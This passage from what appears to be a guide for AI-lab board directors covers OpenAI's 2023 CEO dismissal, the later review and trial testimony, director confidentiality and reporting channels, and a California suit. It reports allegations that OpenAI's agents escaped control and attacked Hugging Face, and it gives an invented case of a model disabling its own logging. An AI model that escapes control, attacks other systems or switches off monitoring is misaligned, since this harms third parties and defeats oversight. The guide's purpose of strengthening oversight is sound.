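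At a meeting during the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right in principle, since a nonprofit set up to benefit humanity might sometimes do that best by closing. But her answer gave staff very little reason to stay. Fortune (2023) reports that Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

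On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What the outside review found

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

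The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The directors had moved quickly, without telling key stakeholders beforehand, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

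The summary contains one finding that helps the old directors. WilmerHale judged that their public statement had accurately described their decision and their reasons.

### What the 2026 trial added

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* testified about all this in May 2026, and some of the documents became public. The testimony and documents support the directors' account of why they acted, but also show how little the directors had prepared.

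McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She cited resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior leaders. Toner also described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event.

The evidence behind the memo was weaker than it looked. Sutskever had relied on Murati for much of it, including the claim that Altman had misled her about a safety review, and he never spoke to the lawyer the claim concerned. He admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

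Murati had supplied much of the evidence but would not defend the decision. Toner testified, as Field reports, that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, in which she told him what the directors were thinking.

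Altman disputed this portrayal. When asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that finding in less than two hours, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

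### Was this a safety dispute?

OpenAI's current leadership has relied on the review to answer its critics. When former directors argued publicly in 2024 that safety concerns had made Altman's removal necessary, the new board replied that the review had found otherwise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

The former directors could accept most of the review's findings and still disagree with that conclusion. A part-time board learns about safety mainly from the chief executive. If the directors can't believe what they're told, they can't oversee safety, even if no particular model has frightened them. At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.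 Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

A less flattering reading is that four directors made the most drastic decision open to them because of management complaints, mostly from one executive, that they hadn't checked. The trial evidence fits this reading well.

Both seem partly right. The directors had a real problem that was relevant to safety, but they had not established the facts well enough to convince anyone else. Nobody has shown that Altman's removal would have made OpenAI's models safer, or that his return made them more dangerous. But because the removal failed, the board lost two directors who cared a lot about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried their replacements lacked the same kind of experience.

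### What to do differently

The review of Altman's dismissal took three months and began only after he had been dismissed. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it should commission a smaller review before voting on dismissal. Outside lawyers could take the three or four most serious claims, find the original documents, and speak to everyone directly involved. In OpenAI's case that would have included the lawyer who had supposedly cleared the model to skip review. The chief executive should get a chance to answer before the vote.

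Sutskever had some reason to fear warning Altman, because a chief executive who hears of an inquiry early can lobby directors and staff. The board can reduce this risk by ordering the company to preserve documents, keeping the inquiry among the outside directors, and leaving only a day or two between the chief executive's answer and the decision.

The directors also need to know who will support their decision. The board isn't ready to act until the interim chief executive has read the evidence and agreed, without hesitation, to take the job and to say publicly that the decision was right. The board should also ask who could make the decision fail, which at a lab means the senior researchers and the companies that supply money and computing power.

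An investor director may be more useful here than anyone else on the board. Investors helped undo the 2023 decision, and none of them had a director who could have explained it. If the board authorises it, an investor director can brief the main funders shortly before the announcement and ask them not to offer jobs to the lab's staff.

Finally, the announcement should include specific facts. "Not consistently candid" was accurate, by WilmerHale's account, but nobody outside the board could tell what it meant. Company lawyers will worry about defamation and advise saying less, but the directors could still publish two or three documented examples that the lawyers have checked, and give staff a fuller account in person the same day. None of this guarantees success, since staff with a lot of stock and a job offer from Microsoft might have revolted even if the dismissal had been run perfectly.

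### What a director may say outside the boardroom

A director owes the company confidentiality under the duty of loyalty, and often under a written policy, so the director can't send a test result to a journalist, a friend at another lab, or a worried investor just because the board made a bad decision. The main exception is talking to a personal lawyer, and the director should find one before a crisis.

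Legal advice to the company needs particular care. The privilege that lets the company withhold this advice from courts and opponents belongs to the company, so a single director can't waive it. Passing the advice on could also let people who are suing the lab demand to see it. But privilege covers only communications between the company and its lawyers, not the underlying facts. If agents attacked another company, that fact doesn't become privileged because a lawyer wrote a memo about it, though the director still can't repeat the lawyer's opinion that the attack broke the law.

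A director whom a fund formally appointed may be able to share a good deal of information with the fund unless an agreement forbids it. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange* (2023), a Delaware judge held that a company could not withhold from a venture fund legal advice the company had received while the fund's partner was on its board. The company could have prevented this with a confidentiality agreement or a separate committee, but had used neither.

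That reasoning is much weaker at Anthropic, where no investor has had a board seat to fill since the company went public. At any lab, the safest course is for the director to ask the board to approve a specific message, such as "the board has commissioned a safety review, and the launch may move by two weeks", and to name the people at the fund who may hear it. Those people must then not trade the lab's stock.

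Several authorities can receive a concern, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Authority | What it can act on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, which members of the public may report as well as labs | The legal definition is narrow |
| California's attorney general | Breaches of SB 53, misleading safety claims, and OpenAI's 2025 commitments | SB 53's protection against retaliation covers employees, so an outside director probably lacks it |
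| Delaware's attorney general | OpenAI's commitments to the state | Of little use at other labs |
| The SEC | Companies that mislead investors, including about safety | A lab that describes a terrible risk honestly may break no securities law |
| The EU's AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models | Lawyers may dispute whether it covers unreleased research models |
| The FBI or the police | A cyberattack or other crime in progress | They can't judge whether a release is wise |

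Federal law gives some protection to a director who reports suspected lawbreaking. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SEC rules also forbid obstructing anyone from telling the agency about possible securities violations. Neither helps a director who thinks a lawful release is reckless. Reporting such a release to a regulator could well breach the director's duty, and the director would need to believe that the danger justified it.

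A director who reports ignored warnings to an outside authority should normally tell the board first, unless doing so would let someone destroy evidence or would waste time in an emergency. The report should contain facts and dates, leave out legal advice and dangerous technical details, and go to one authority that can act on it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A regulator may not act until the damage is done. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. He also sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety.

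The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

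These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them by early December. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what the two sides count as losing control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The first point has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's incident was larger, and OpenAI had more time to notice it.

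The suit relies on California's laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works, pay penalties, and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Unlike a shareholder suing over bad oversight, he doesn't have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. A board that feels safe under Delaware's lenient oversight rules could therefore still see the company sued over the same ignored warnings.

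For a director, the disputed subpoenas may matter most. When a regulator asks about an incident, the director should ask to see the request and the company's answer. If the answer leaves out incidents that the board knows about, the director should ask the general counsel in writing why they were omitted. There may be a good legal reason, but the board should hear it before the company has to explain it in court.

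### A disputed warning two weeks before a release

In this invented example, a lab plans to release a model in two weeks. Its board has two executives, one investor director and four independent directors. An outside evaluator tells the investor director that the model switched off its own logging in 6 of 40 test scenarios. Management replies that the evaluator tested an old version.

| Day | What the director does | Votes needed |
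|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the warning to every director, and asks management which version the evaluator tested and who has checked the fix | None |
| 3 | Learns that engineers changed the model after the test but nobody has repeated it, and asks for the logs | None |
| 4 | Asks for the question and answer to go in the minutes, and asks the chair to call a meeting | None, though some bylaws require two or more directors to call one |
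| 5 | Talks to the four independent directors without the executives | None |
| 6 | Proposes that the evaluator repeat the test on the final version, and that the release wait for the result | Four |
| 7–11 | Reads the logs and answers colleagues' questions while the test runs | None |
| 12 | Sends round the result with management's written reply | None |
| 13 | Proposes a two-week delay to fix the fault and test again | Four |
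| 14 | If the motion fails, records a dissent and considers who else can act | None |

On day 6 the board votes on the two parts of the proposal separately. Five directors vote to repeat the test, because it is cheap, but only three vote to hold the release. The director doesn't get the delay but will get the evidence, which is a decent result.

The new test finds 2 failures in 40 trials, and management points out that the failure rate has fallen from 15% to 5%. With so few trials, though, the true rate could still be as high as about 15% at 95% confidence, so the fix may have done very little. A model that turns off its logging even occasionally may also do so when the logs would show it misbehaving. The director should raise both points with colleagues before the vote on day 13.

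The two executives will probably oppose a delay, so the director needs three of the four independent directors. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing and they decide separately, the motion passes 31% of the time. If the logs and conversations raise that chance to 70%, it passes 65% of the time. The real odds would differ because colleagues influence one another, but a week of patient explanation could help more than a good speech at the meeting.

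The investor director's own vote matters too. If the director recused themselves because of the fund's stake, the motion would need votes from all four independent directors. Even if each were 70% likely to support it, it would pass only 24% of the time.

If a motion to stop the release fails by four votes to three, the director should have the dissent and the reasons recorded, then check whether anyone else can stop it. If the safety committee can halt a model itself, two members of a three-person committee could stop the release. If the fund or an outside reviewer holds a veto that covers the release, the director should ask the company's lawyers that day how to notify whoever holds it. At a lab like Anthropic or OpenAI, the director could ask the chair to arrange a call with the trustees or the nonprofit's directors. They probably couldn't replace any directors by the next morning, but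 the call might change a vote.

The director would be justified in reporting the lab to California if its published framework required a successful retest before release, because the lab would then be about to break the law. If the framework left the decision to management, the director would probably have no breach to report.

The lab can still withdraw the model after launch. Before the meeting on day 13 ends, the director should therefore propose that management report every case of disabled logging within 24 hours, and that the board meet again after one week of public use. Colleagues who have just voted against a delay may find these proposals hard to refuse.
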